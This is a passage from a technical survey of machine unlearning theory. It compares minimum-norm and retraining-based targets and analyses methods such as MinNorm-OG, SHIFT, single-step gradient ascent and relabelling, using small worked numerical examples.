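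The theorem does not save computation, however. Since X_rθ* equals the vector of retained labels y_r, the formula equals X_rᵀ(X_r X_rᵀ)⁻¹y_r, which is the formula for computing the shortest fit to D_r from scratch. The linear case is useful mainly for checking a method intended for neural networks.

### Making the definition computable

In a neural network, the models that fit D_r form a complicated curved set, and searching it for the simplest one may be as hard as training again. Block and colleagues therefore replace the set with a flat approximation around θ*. Let f(θ, x) be the model's output for input x, and let Δ be the change to the parameters. For a small change,

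f(θ* + Δ, x) ≈ f(θ*, x) + ∇f(θ*, x)ᵀΔ

The original model already gives the right output for each retained example, so the fit is preserved to a first approximation if the last term is zero. This means Δ must be orthogonal to the model's gradient on every retained example. For a linear model, the gradient is the input itself and the approximation is exact, so the slides by Block and colleagues state the linear result for any complexity measure R.

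This approach avoids the problem with loss-gradient methods because the gradient of the output, unlike that of the loss, generally does not vanish when the model fits the data exactly. Block and colleagues note that the method needs only the model gradients on the retained set at the original solution. A developer who has already deleted D_f can therefore still use it, but could not use the version of the Newton step that needs the gradient on the forgotten examples.

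Minimising R under the flat constraint can give a badly wrong result, because the approximation is good only near θ*. Block and colleagues show this with a two-point example. The two points of the running example also show it when the model is a network with one hidden neuron and no activation function. The neuron computes aᵀx, and an output weight c multiplies the result, so the network predicts wᵀx with w = c·a. Setting c = 1 and a = (1, 1, 0) gives the original predictor, w = (1, 1, 0).

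For the retained input (1, 0, 0), the gradient of the output is 1 with respect to c and (1, 0, 0) with respect to a. The flat constraint is therefore

change in c + change in a₁ = 0

One permitted change raises c from 1 to 2 and lowers a from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0), which makes the new predictor w = (0, 0, 0). No predictor is shorter, so this change is optimal when R is the length of w. But the network now predicts 0 for the retained point, whose label is 1. This error of −1 equals the product of the two changes, 1 × (−1), which the approximation ignores.

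To prevent this, Block and colleagues add a penalty R̂ on the drift away from θ*. The full problem is to minimise

R(θ* + Δ) + R̂(Δ) subject to ∇f(θ*, xᵢ)ᵀΔ = 0 for every retained example i

The penalty can discourage large changes, or it can forbid changes to certain parameters. The theorems for networks depend on choosing a penalty that suits the architecture.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no activation function between them:

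f(θ, x) = cᵀA_{L−1} ⋯ A₁x

Here L is the number of layers, A₁ to A_{L−1} are matrices, and c is the vector of output weights. The network computes wᵀx for a single vector w, called the predictor, so it can represent only linear functions. Many different sets of matrices give the same predictor. Block and colleagues consider two complexity measures for such networks.

One measure is the length of the predictor, ‖w‖. For this measure they prove that, with a suitable drift penalty, the solution of the relaxed problem also solves the original two-level problem exactly. A penalty that prevents any change to the layers after the first is enough. With those layers fixed, the output is a linear function of A₁, so the flat constraint is exact. Unless the later layers multiply everything by zero, changes to A₁ can add any vector to w, and the constraint requires this vector to be perpendicular to the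 retained inputs. The problem is then the same as for an ordinary linear model, and the new predictor is the projection of the old one. In the one-neuron example, c stays at 1 and a becomes (1, 0, 0).

The other measure is ‖θ‖, the length of the vector of all parameters. In the one-neuron network a = w/c, so the squared length is

c² + ‖w‖²/c²

For a given predictor, this is smallest when c² = ‖w‖, where it equals 2‖w‖. With L layers, the minimum is L‖w‖^(2/L), by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. This minimum grows with ‖w‖, so the shortest parameter vector that fits D_r always gives the shortest predictor that fits D_r, and the two measures lead to the same predictions.

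The two measures treat the layers differently. The predictor (1, 0, 0) can come from c = 1 and a = (1, 0, 0), or from c = 2 and a = (0.5, 0, 0). The first measure gives both networks the value 1. Under the second, the first network is simpler because its squared length is 2, compared with 4.25 for the other.

### Two-layer networks

For two-layer networks with an activation function, Block and colleagues measure complexity by counting active neurons, which are hidden neurons whose output weight and at least one input weight are non-zero. They prove that, with a specific drift penalty, solving the relaxed problem gives a network that fits D_r exactly and has no more active neurons than D_r has examples.

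A bound of this kind holds even if the developer changes only the output weights. Let hᵢ be the list of neuron i's outputs on the retained inputs, and let cᵢ be its output weight. The network's predictions are then the sum of the vectors cᵢhᵢ. If there are more active neurons than retained examples, the vectors hᵢ are linearly dependent, so Σ bᵢhᵢ = 0 for some weights bᵢ that are not all zero. Subtracting any multiple of the weights bᵢ from the output weights leaves every retained prediction unchanged. The developer can choose the multiple so that one output weight becomes zero, which removes a neuron, and can repeat this until the remaining vectors are linearly independent.

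For example, take two retained inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 2, and three ReLU neurons with input weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Their outputs on the two inputs are

h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (0, 1), h₃ = (1, 1)

With output weights (1, 1, 1), the network predicts 2 for both inputs. Since h₁ + h₂ − h₃ = 0, the developer can add (1, 1, −1) to the output weights and get (2, 2, 0), which still fits. The two remaining vectors are independent, so the procedure stops with two neurons. However, subtracting (1, 1, −1) instead would have given (0, 0, 2), which fits the same data with one neuron.

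The theorem guarantees the upper bound but not the minimum, so the method may not find the model that the definition specifies. Even the best choice of output weights can leave more neurons than necessary, because different input weights might allow a smaller network.

The bound is also informative only for very wide networks. If the hidden layer has 1,000 neurons and D_r has 500 examples, at least half the neurons become inactive. If D_r has 50,000 examples, the original network already satisfies the bound.

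### The algorithm MinNorm-OG

Block and colleagues turn their framework into MinNorm-OG, a practical algorithm for neural networks. The algorithm uses the squared length of the parameter vector as R and λ‖Δ‖² as the drift penalty, with λ ≥ 0. It uses small batches of retained examples because the gradients for the whole retain set can take up too much memory. For a network with 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 retained images, storing one gradient per image in 32-bit numbers would take about 330 gigabytes, and a classifier with several outputs could need several gradients per image.

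Starting from θ*, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of retained examples and compute the gradient of the model's output on each.
2. Split the current parameter vector into p, which lies in the span of those gradients, and q, which is at right angles to all of them.
3. Keep p and multiply q by λ/(1 + λ).
4. Take an ordinary gradient step to reduce the loss on the batch.

Step 3 solves the relaxed problem exactly for the batch. The change Δ must be at right angles to the gradients, so it affects only q, and the algorithm minimises ‖q + Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = −q/(1 + λ), which multiplies q by λ/(1 + λ). One step removes all of q when λ = 0, half of it when λ = 1, and a tenth when λ = 9.

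In the running example with λ = 1, the parameters go from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0), then (1, 0.25, 0), and so on. The prediction for the retained point stays at 1, so step 4 changes nothing. After ten rounds the second entry is about 0.001.

With several batches, step 3 also worsens the fit to examples outside the current batch. Suppose D_r has a second point, (0, 0, 1) with label 1, and the original model is (1, 1, 1). The target model is then (1, 0, 1). If the first batch contains only the point (1, 0, 0) and λ is zero, the algorithm moves the model to (1, 0, 0), which predicts 0 for the second point instead of 1.

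A larger λ makes the damage easier to repair. With λ = 9, step 3 on the first point gives (1, 0.9, 0.9), and the gradient step changes nothing because the first point still fits. On the second point, step 3 gives (0.9, 0.81, 0.9). If the gradient step then corrects half of the prediction error, the result is (0.9, 0.81, 0.95). The unwanted second entry shrinks by 19% in every pass through the two points and is about 0.015 after 20 passes. The third entry ends up alternating between about 0.82 and 0.91 instead of returning to 1, because each pass shrinks it by a tenth and then corrects only half of the error.

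The developer can fix this by raising λ towards the end of the run, so that step 3 hardly changes the parameters and step 4 restores the fit. In this example, the first and third entries then return to 1, while the second stays near 0.015. The result depends on the schedule for λ as well as on the definition.

In a nonlinear network, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the algorithm must recompute them for every batch. The theorems of Block and colleagues do not guarantee that MinNorm-OG reaches the model with the smallest parameter norm that fits the retained data in an ordinary deep network, so evidence of how well it works there has to come from experiments.

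### How the target depends on R

Two reasonable complexity measures can give different targets for the same retained data. Suppose D_r contains only the input (2, 1, 0) with label 5. If R is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, the target is the multiple of the input that fits the label. This is (2, 1, 0), since 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. If R is instead the sum of the absolute values of the weights, the target puts all the weight on the largest input value, which gives (2.5, 0, 0). Its sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for (2, 1, 0).

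Both choices satisfy the definition and use only D_r. But for a forgotten input (0, 1, 0), the first target predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The definition gives the developer no reason to prefer either prediction.

Even a change of units can change the target. Suppose the second input value was in metres and the developer converts it to centimetres, so that the retained input becomes (2, 100, 0). The shortest fitting model is now about (0.001, 0.05, 0), or (0.001, 5, 0) when converted back to metres. Its prediction for the forgotten input, which is (0, 100, 0) in the new units, has risen from 1 to about 5, though the underlying facts are the same.

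The choice of R also affects accuracy on new data. Block and colleagues list good generalisation as a key property of their target, but this holds only when R suits the problem. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) notes that the choice among the infinitely many fitting models can "drastically affect generalization performance", and calls the minimum norm a natural choice when the truth has a simple structure, such as a small norm. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) reports a more extreme result for a linear model, where changing the norm can switch the outcome between exact recovery of the true parameters and trivial error, even though the selected model fits the training data exactly in both cases.

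A developer could choose R to match the training method. According to *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026), earlier work showed that the choice of optimisation algorithm steers training towards a particular minimum-norm solution. The reason for using R would then be that it picks out the model training would have produced, and simplicity would only be a way to compute that model.

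### When R itself contains the forgotten data

A unique minimiser does not guarantee forgetting. This is a deduction from the definition, not a result reported by Block and colleagues. Let R be the distance from the original model:

R(θ) = ‖θ − θ*‖

The original model θ* fits D_r and is at distance zero from itself, while every other model is at a positive distance. θ* is therefore the unique target, and the developer can satisfy the definition by doing nothing. The forgotten data influence the target through R, because R depends on θ*.

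Distance from some other fixed point is acceptable if the developer chose the point before seeing any data. If the point is (0, 1, 0), the target in the running example is (1, 1, 0). This equals θ* but reveals nothing about D_f, just as honest retraining from that point would reveal nothing. An auditor has to know how the developer chose a measure to check whether it is suitable, because a formula that looks harmless may hide the forgotten data in a constant.

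MinNorm-OG contains a mild version of the same problem, because its drift penalty is a distance from the current parameters, which start at θ*. In a linear model, if the algorithm uses the whole retain set at each step, k steps with a fixed λ leave

θ = θ_r + (λ/(1 + λ))ᵏ z

For any positive λ, the remaining gap is never exactly zero and still points in the direction of z. In the running example with λ = 1, the model after ten steps is (1, 0.001, 0), so an observer can tell that a forgotten input had a non-zero second entry. A very small weight revealed a deleted example in the same way in the regression of Guo and colleagues.

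Much less noise than before could hide this remainder. If the developer knows that the original gap is at most 1, ten halvings reduce it to at most 1/1,024. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian formula from the strongly convex theory then gives a noise standard deviation of about 0.05 per parameter, compared with 48 for the original model. The guarantee would be relative to the shortest fitting model with the same noise added. For neural networks, this method can't provide that guarantee without a bound on the distance to the target.

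### When several models are equally simple

It also follows from the definition that it can fail when R has several minimisers. If the retained input is again (2, 1, 0) with label 5, and R is the largest absolute value of any entry in the model, the smallest possible R is 5/3. Every vector (5/3, 5/3, t) with t between −5/3 and 5/3 achieves it. If the forgotten example was (0, 0, 1) with label 1, the original model may have been (5/3, 5/3, 1), which has the smallest R both among the models that fit D and among those that fit D_r. The original model therefore satisfies the definition, even though R is an ordinary norm that the developer chose without using D_f.

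In deep linear networks, ties arise whenever R measures only the predictor. The penalty that forbids changes to later layers gives the right predictor but keeps those layers as they were after training on D. Suppose the original one-neuron network had the shortest parameter vector that fits D. Its predictor (1, 1, 0) has length √2, so its output weight is c = √(√2) ≈ 1.19. After unlearning, the first layer is about (0.84, 0, 0), and c is still 1.19. The network makes the same predictions as the shortest network trained on D_r, but that network's output weight would be 1.

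An observer who can see the parameters and knows how the developer trained the original model can square 1.19 to get 1.41, the length of the original predictor. The length of the new predictor, calculated from the retained data, is 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of the gap z is 2 − 1 = 1. This tells the observer how far the forgotten example moved the predictor, but not in which direction. An observer who can only query the network for predictions cannot work out this distance.

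The definition allows more traces of the forgotten data to remain in the weights when the network has more neurons. Let two neurons have input weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), and let both output weights be 1. The predictor is (1, 0, 0), the shortest that fits, but both neurons still have a component along z, and these components cancel in the sum. Using the length of all parameters as R would exclude this network, because its squared length is 5 and a squared length of 2 is enough to fit the retained data.

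Choosing the model with the shortest parameter vector still leaves some ties. Reversing the signs of both layers in a two-layer linear network changes neither its predictions nor the length of its parameter vector. Swapping two hidden neurons in an ordinary network, along with their weights, also changes neither, so ten distinct neurons can appear in about 3.6 million orders. These ties are harmless if the developer breaks them at random or by a fixed rule that uses only D_r. Otherwise the choice could, in principle, carry information about D_f.

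The two-layer theorem leaves a larger gap, because its complexity measure does not depend on the weights' values. Setting a neuron's output weight to zero removes its effect on the predictions, but its input weights, which training on D produced, remain in the stored model. Block and colleagues therefore add a pruning step that removes the inactive neurons, and they claim that this leaves no trace. That is true of the deleted neurons, but if the method does not change the input weights, every surviving neuron still has weights that depend on the forgotten examples.

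Pruning may even remove nothing. Suppose the network in the running example has one ReLU neuron, with input weights (1, 1, 0) and output weight 1. It predicts 1 for the retained input (1, 0, 0) and 3 for the forgotten input (1, 2, 0), so it fits both points. A network with no active neurons would predict 0 for everything, so fitting the retained point takes at least one. The original model is therefore already one of the simplest by this measure. Its only neuron is active, so pruning leaves the network unchanged, and it still predicts the forgotten label exactly.

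The result is the opposite if the original network has two ReLU neurons, with input weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and both output weights equal to 1. This network makes the same predictions as the first one when no input is negative. The second neuron outputs zero on the retained input, so the developer can remove that neuron, and the prediction for the forgotten input falls from 3 to 1. Whether counting neurons leads to forgetting therefore depends on how the original network stored the example.

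The two cases differ when we measure the length of all parameters. The one-neuron network that fits both points has squared length 3. Changing its input weights to (1, 0, 0) reduces the squared length to 2, and the network still fits the retained point. With this measure, the original network no longer satisfies the definition, but the two-layer theorem no longer applies either.

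## Theory of the second candidate: the model that training would have reached

The second candidate is the model that the original training procedure would have produced on D_r, with the same loss, starting point and sources of randomness. The training procedure determines which of the models that fit D_r is the target, so the developer doesn't need to choose a complexity measure. Retraining on D_r produces this model but takes a lot of compute. For some kinds of model, theorists can calculate where training would end without running it.

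### Fine-tuning from a base model

Developers rarely train a language model from zero for each new task. They take a base model θ_b, which has already learned from a large body of text, and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset D to get θ*. Retraining then means fine-tuning θ_b again on D_r alone. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, calculate the result for a linearized model, whose output changes in proportion to the change in the parameters:

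f(θ, x) = f(θ_b, x) + ∇f(θ_b, x)ᵀ(θ − θ_b)

This is Block and colleagues' flat approximation, taken around θ_b instead of θ*. As in linear regression, gradient descent keeps the displacement θ − θ_b in the span of the output's gradients on the training examples, so training to an exact fit ends at the model closest to θ_b that fits the data.

Let P_r be the projection onto the span of the gradients on the retained examples. Both θ* and θ_r fit D_r, so the difference between them changes no retained prediction and is at right angles to every retained gradient. The displacement θ_r − θ_b lies in the span of those gradients. It must therefore be the projection of θ* − θ_b onto that span, which gives

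θ_r = θ_b + P_r(θ* − θ_b)

In the running example, the retained input is (1, 0, 0) with label 1 and the forgotten input is (1, 2, 0) with label 3. The base model is θ_b = (0, 0, 5). Training on both points doesn't change the third entry and ends at θ* = (1, 1, 5). The displacement from θ_b to θ* is (1, 1, 0), and its projection onto the retained input is (1, 0, 0). Adding this projection to θ_b gives the target, (1, 0, 5).

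The shortest fitting vector is (1, 0, 0). Both targets predict 1 for the forgotten input, but for the input (0, 0, 1) the shortest vector predicts 0 and the other target predicts 5. In a language model, the 5 could stand for something the base model learned in pretraining, such as grammar, that was neither included in D nor contradicted by it. A developer who asked for the shortest parameter vector would delete this knowledge along with the forgotten record.

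The simplest-model definition gives the same target as retraining if the developer changes R to the distance from the base model, ‖θ − θ_b‖. Every model (1, s, t) fits the retained point, and its squared distance from the base model (0, 0, 5) is 1 + s² + (t − 5)², which is smallest at (1, 0, 5).

This choice of R is safe only if θ_b never saw D_f. Suppose the pretraining text also contained the forgotten record, and the base model was already (1, 1, 5). Fine-tuning on D_r would change nothing, so the formula would return (1, 1, 5), which still predicts the forgotten label exactly. A weaker trace would also remain if the base model were (0, 0.5, 5). The formula would then give (1, 0.5, 5), which predicts 2 for the forgotten input instead of 1. Luong and Chen restrict their method to knowledge from an identifiable fine-tuning stage, because there may be no earlier copy of the model without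 the pretraining knowledge.

### Shrinking the model and refitting it

The projection P_r involves at least one gradient per retained example, each as long as the parameter vector. Luong and Chen avoid computing it by using a two-stage procedure. The developer first moves the model a fraction ρ of the way back to θ_b, which removes that fraction of everything fine-tuning added. The developer then trains the model on D_r until it fits again. This restores only what the retained data support, because the gradient steps stay within the span of the retained gradients.

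With ρ = ½, the first stage takes θ* = (1, 1, 5) to (0.5, 0.5, 5). Training on the retained point then raises the first entry back to 1 and gives (1, 0.5, 5), which is halfway from θ* to the target. In general, if Π(θ) is the result of applying both stages to θ,

Π(θ*) = θ* + ρ(θ_r − θ*)

The developer can therefore multiply the observed change by 1/ρ and reach the target in one step. Here the change is (0, −0.5, 0), and adding twice this to (1, 1, 5) gives (1, 0, 5).

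The retrained model θ_r is the only one that the operation leaves unchanged. Any model it leaves unchanged must fit D_r, because the second stage ends with an exact fit. For a model θ that fits D_r, the operation removes a fraction ρ of the part of θ − θ_b that lies outside the span of the retained gradients. Among models that fit D_r, only θ_r has no such part. Gradient ascent on the forget set, by contrast, keeps lowering the likelihood of the forgotten examples after the model has passed θ_r.

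The result depends on a complete refit. With squared loss ½(xᵀθ − y)² and a step size of 0.1, sixteen steps restore only about 81% of what the first stage removed from the first entry. The model then ends at about (0.91, 0.5, 5), and doubling the change gives (0.81, 0, 5). This extrapolation removes the forgotten part but also doubles the error in the retained prediction.

A real network is not linear either. Luong and Chen tested the operation on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, that had been fine-tuned on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. After they corrected for changes on unrelated text, the extrapolated change lowered the log-probability of the forgotten answers by 1.9 nats (natural-log units) per token, about 80% of the true gap of 2.45 between θ* and the retrained model. But it also raised the log-probability of answers about authors the model had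 never seen, by 0.96 nats per token, and refitting for longer did not reduce this side effect.

They therefore discard the shrunken model and use only its predictions. In the linearized model the outputs are linear in the parameters, so extrapolating the change in the outputs gives the retrained model's outputs. Their method, SHIFT, trains the current model towards these extrapolated predictions on the forget set while holding its predictions on D_r fixed. It then repeats the process from the new model. On language models, SHIFT came closer on average to the retrained model than eleven other methods did.

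### Classification and the largest margin

With logistic loss, training never reaches a final parameter vector. For an example with label y = ±1 and model output Φ(θ; x), the loss is log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = yΦ(θ; x) is the example's margin. This loss is positive for every finite q. Once a model classifies every example correctly, making its parameters larger lowers the loss further, so the parameters grow without limit. But their direction converges, and that direction determines how the model classifies.

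The stationarity condition behind the reconstruction attack of Haim and colleagues describes this direction: θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ), with weights λᵢ ≥ 0. It is one of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a minimum under constraints. The problem here is to find the shortest θ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A KKT point meets this constraint, and any example with a positive weight has a margin of exactly 1.

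For a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin vector satisfies the KKT conditions. Suppose the retained input is (1, 0, 0) and the forgotten input is (0, 1, 0), both with label +1. The shortest vector with both margins at least 1 is (1, 1, 0), in which each example has weight 1. Without the forgotten example, the shortest vector is (1, 0, 0).

By the stationarity condition, the trained vector is a sum of contributions, one from each training example, and the loss gradient on an example points along that example's contribution. One step of gradient ascent on the forgotten example, with the right step size, can therefore subtract its contribution exactly. In the worked example, this step changes (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0).

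*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) turns this idea into a definition of successful unlearning with three error terms. A vector is an (ε,δ)-approximate KKT point if all margins are at least 1, the two sides of the stationarity condition differ by a vector of length at most ε, and λᵢ times the amount by which margin i exceeds 1 is at most δ. An unlearning algorithm is (ε,δ,τ)-successful if, for every example it may have to forget, its output has a cosine similarity of at least 1 − τ with some (ε,δ)-approximate KKT point for the remaining data. These ε and δ are geometric errors, unrelated to the probabilities in (ε,δ)-unlearning. Retraining meets the definition with τ = 0 and with ε and δ that approach zero as training continues.

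They prove that a single ascent step of the right size succeeds for linear classifiers and for two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights, provided the inputs are nearly orthogonal and have squared lengths between 0.9 and 1.1. For a linear model trained on m examples, the inner product of any two distinct inputs must be at most ε_d/(4m) in absolute value, where ε_d is below 0.1. If the original model is an exact KKT point, the unlearned model has the direction of an approximate KKT point with ε = 0 and δ = 7.2ε_d/m. Because the linear problem has only one solution, they also show that the unlearned vector points in nearly the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier for D_r.

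For a network with n hidden neurons, the limit on the inner products falls to ε_d/(4mn), with ε_d at most 0.01. When unlearning again starts from an exact KKT point, the errors are ε = 23ε_d/√m, δ = 22.6ε_d/m and τ = 82ε_d/m. The proof is harder because removing one contribution can switch a neuron on or off for a retained example, which changes the gradients. Melamed and colleagues handle this by comparing the unlearned network with a slightly corrected one that keeps the original pattern of active neurons. They also prove that, for data from two clusters in high dimensions, the network classifies new points correctly with high probability both before and after unlearning.

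### What near-orthogonality rules out

When inputs overlap, subtracting one example's contribution leaves the other examples with the wrong weights. Let the retained inputs be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the forgotten input (0.6, 0, 0.8), all with label +1. The maximum-margin classifier for all three is (1, 1, 0.5), which is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights 0.625 for the first retained example, 1 for the second and 0.625 for the forgotten one. Subtracting the forgotten example's contribution gives (0.625, 1, 0), but the maximum-margin classifier for the retained data is (1, 1, 0).

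The forgotten example had supplied part of the first retained example's margin, and the remaining weights do not change to make up for its removal. The cosine similarity with the correct answer is still 0.97, but an observer who knows D_r can see that the first entry is too small and infer that the missing example resembled the first retained one.

The theorem's assumption is very strict. With 100 examples, 100 neurons and ε_d = 0.01, no inner product may exceed 0.00000025. Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√d, so random inputs would need about 16 trillion dimensions to meet this limit. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and similar images overlap far more than random vectors do.

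The method may work outside these limits. Melamed and colleagues tried it on ten points in 1,000 dimensions. Random inner products in that setting are around 0.03, more than a hundred times what the theorem allows. The step size from the theorem still gave a good result, and step sizes far from it gave a larger ε.

### A necessary condition for success

Retraining leads to a KKT point for D_r, so any model that resembles a retrained one must be close to such a point. Melamed and colleagues therefore describe their criterion as a necessary condition. It is not sufficient for nonlinear networks, because they can have many KKT points and retraining reaches only one.

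A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show this. Suppose both output weights are 1 and the retained inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1. At one KKT point, the neurons have input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). At another, both neurons have input weights (0.5, 0.5). Both networks output 1 on each retained input, but on the input (1, −1) the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

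Training can reach either network, depending on the initial weights. If each neuron starts inactive on a different input, it learns only from the other input, and training reaches the first network. If both neurons start with equal positive weights on both inputs, training reaches the second.

A method can meet the criterion perfectly and still reveal the forgotten data. For example, a developer could return the first network when the forgotten label was +1 and the second when it was −1. Both are exact KKT points for D_r, so either one meets the criterion, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the label from the network returned. The (ε,δ)-unlearning definition rules this out because it compares the distribution of outputs with that of retrained models.

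If the forgotten example was off the margin, the original model θ* is already a KKT point for D_r, so the criterion also accepts it. The right step size is then zero, even though the gradient on the forgotten example is nonzero.

### Why gradient ascent works here despite the vanishing-gradient theorem

The vanishing-gradient theorem of Block and colleagues applies only when the model exactly minimizes each example's loss. Logistic loss has no minimum, so its gradient shrinks during training but never reaches zero.

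A large enough step size can compensate for a small gradient. In the linear example with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), training produces vectors of the form c(1, 1, 0), where c grows over time. The loss gradient on the forgotten example is −(0, 1, 0)/(1 + e^c). To remove the forgotten part c(0, 1, 0) in one step, the step size must therefore be

β = c(1 + e^c)

This is about 3.7 when c = 1, 747 when c = 5 and 220,000 when c = 10. The longer the developer trained the original model, the larger the step has to be. Doubling the correct step at c = 5 gives (5, −5, 0), which confidently assigns the forgotten input to the wrong class.

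Replacing the large step with many small ones makes it harder to stop at the right point. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent needs about 1,500 steps to lower the second entry from 5 to 0, but only about 60 more to reach −5, because the gradient has grown by then. The forgotten example's loss gives no indication that ascent should stop at 0.

Squared loss behaves the same way just before an exact fit. Suppose the forgotten input (0, 1, 0) has label 1 and training stops when the model's second entry is 0.99. The gradient is −0.01·(0, 1, 0), and a step size of 99 removes the forgotten part. If training continues to 0.9999, the step size has to be 9,999. At exactly 1 the gradient is zero and no step size works, as Block and colleagues prove. The two results therefore agree, because the theorem describes the limit at which the step size that Melamed and colleagues need becomes infinite.

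### Relabelling the forgotten examples

Many practical methods relabel the forgotten examples, often at random, and continue training from θ*. Yang, He and colleagues (2024) asked in *MUSO* whether this can ever reproduce the retrained parameters exactly. They studied random-feature models, which have a fixed, random first layer and train only the output weights. Such a model is linear in the first layer's features.

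In this setting, relabelling gives exactly the retrained model θ_r if the new labels are θ_r's predictions on the forgotten inputs. Training from θ* on D_r and the relabelled examples changes θ* only by a weighted sum of the training feature vectors. θ_r also differs from θ* by such a sum, and it fits all the labels in the new dataset. When no feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, only one model has both properties, so training ends at θ_r.

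The developer can calculate these labels without retraining. If θ_init is the vector of initial output weights, the new label for a forgotten example with features x is

xᵀ(θ_init + P_r(θ* − θ_init))

The expression in brackets is Luong and Chen's formula, with the initial weights in place of the base model. In the running example with θ* = (1, 1, 5), the forgotten input (1, 2, 0) gets the label 1 instead of 3. Training on it and the retained point then leads to (1, 0, 5).

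Training with any other label does not reach the target. If the developer relabels the forgotten example as 0, training ends at (1, −0.5, 5), and the difference from the target still points in the direction that revealed the forgotten input. If the label is 7, training ends at (1, 3, 5), which is further from the target than θ* was.

Yang and colleagues saw the same effect when a random-feature model of the MNIST digits had to forget a whole class. Before unlearning, the mean squared difference between its parameters and the retrained model's was 0.1027. Random relabelling brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 6.5%, close to the retrained model's 5.3%, but moved the parameters no closer to the retrained ones, with a difference of 0.1037. The calculated labels reduced the difference to 0.0001.

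The exact result holds only if the features stay fixed, the loss is squared error, the model has more features than examples, and every training run converges. The developer must also know θ_init and have access to D_r to compute the projection. But anyone who can compute the bracketed expression already has the retrained model and does not need the labels. In the random-feature model, relabelling therefore explains why a method works but saves no computation.

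In practice, Yang and colleagues apply it to neural networks, treating all the layers before the last as the source of the features. These features change during training, so their algorithm alternates between calculating new labels and updating the network. The algorithm estimates the projection from a sample of the retained data. The proof of exact unlearning no longer applies, and they rely on the features changing little during a short unlearning run.

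### Whether ReLU networks reach the shortest solution

For linear models, the developer can determine which R to use from the starting point and the loss. For ReLU networks, work from 2026 shows that gradient descent usually gets near the shortest parameter vector that fits the retained data, in some sense, without reaching it. If it always reached that vector, the simplest-model definition would describe retraining for these networks too.

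*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies how two-layer networks train with squared loss, tiny initial weights and orthogonal inputs. The loss stays almost constant for long periods and then drops suddenly. At each drop, one neuron grows from near zero and fits every remaining example that activates it and has a label with the same sign as its output weight. The initial weights determine which examples a neuron can fit, and the paper gives an algorithm that predicts the whole sequence from these weights without training the network.

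The shortest solution uses one neuron for all the positive labels and another for all the negative ones. Town and colleagues cite proofs by Etienne Boursier and others that training finds this solution if suitable neurons exist at the start, but fails with high probability unless the network has roughly 2ⁿ or more neurons for n examples. For 50 examples, that is about 10¹⁵ neurons. In narrower networks, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples whose labels share its sign. If all labels are +1 or −1, the squared length of the solution that training reaches is at most five times the minimum, with high probability when there are many examples of each label.

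Two solutions of similar length can still make different predictions. Suppose the retained inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. A network with one neuron that fits both inputs has a squared length of about 2.8, counting the output weight. A network with two neurons that fit one input each has a squared length of 4. For the input (1, −1), the first network predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. So a developer can't determine from a bound on the length what a retrained network would predict for a forgotten example.

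Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied networks with one or two ReLU neurons on random data with many more dimensions than examples. They proved upper and lower bounds of order √(n/d) on the distance between the solution gradient descent reaches and the shortest solution, where n is the number of examples, d is the number of dimensions, and every dimension has variance 1. The lower bound means that gradient descent does not reach the shortest solution exactly, except when a single positive neuron is trained on only positive labels.

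They describe the two solutions as very close, but in this setting, with equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, the gap between them and the length of the shortest solution are both of order √(n/d). As the dimension d grows, the gap shrinks in absolute terms but not relative to that length.

A single neuron with output weight 1 shows where the gap comes from. The training inputs are (1, 0) with label 1 and (0, 1) with label −1, and the input weights start at (0.1, 0.1). The neuron cannot produce a negative output, so its best output on the second input is 0, and the shortest weight vector that fits best is (1, 0). With squared loss and a step size of 0.5, the first step moves the second weight from 0.1 to −0.45. The neuron is then inactive on the second input, so that weight stops changing, and training ends at (1, −0.45). With a step size of 0.05, it ends at about (1, −0.007). The retrained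 model therefore depends even on the step size.

In the same setup, the gradient can also vanish on an example that the model does not fit. If the second example is the one to forget, retraining on the first gives (1, 0.1), while the original model is (1, −0.45). Gradient ascent on the second example cannot reduce this difference, because the neuron is inactive there and the gradient is zero.

A different R might describe ReLU training better than length does, but no single R works in every case. Lai and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir that, even for one ReLU neuron with squared loss, the implicit bias does not exist in the worst case, meaning that no fixed function of the parameters picks out the endpoint of training on every dataset. The endpoint is still at most twice as far from the starting point as the nearest model that fits the data.

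### Estimating R from a training run

A developer could instead try to measure the R that a particular training procedure follows. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) assume that the final parameters minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the measured loss gradient. They then fit the penalty's strength to match that gradient.

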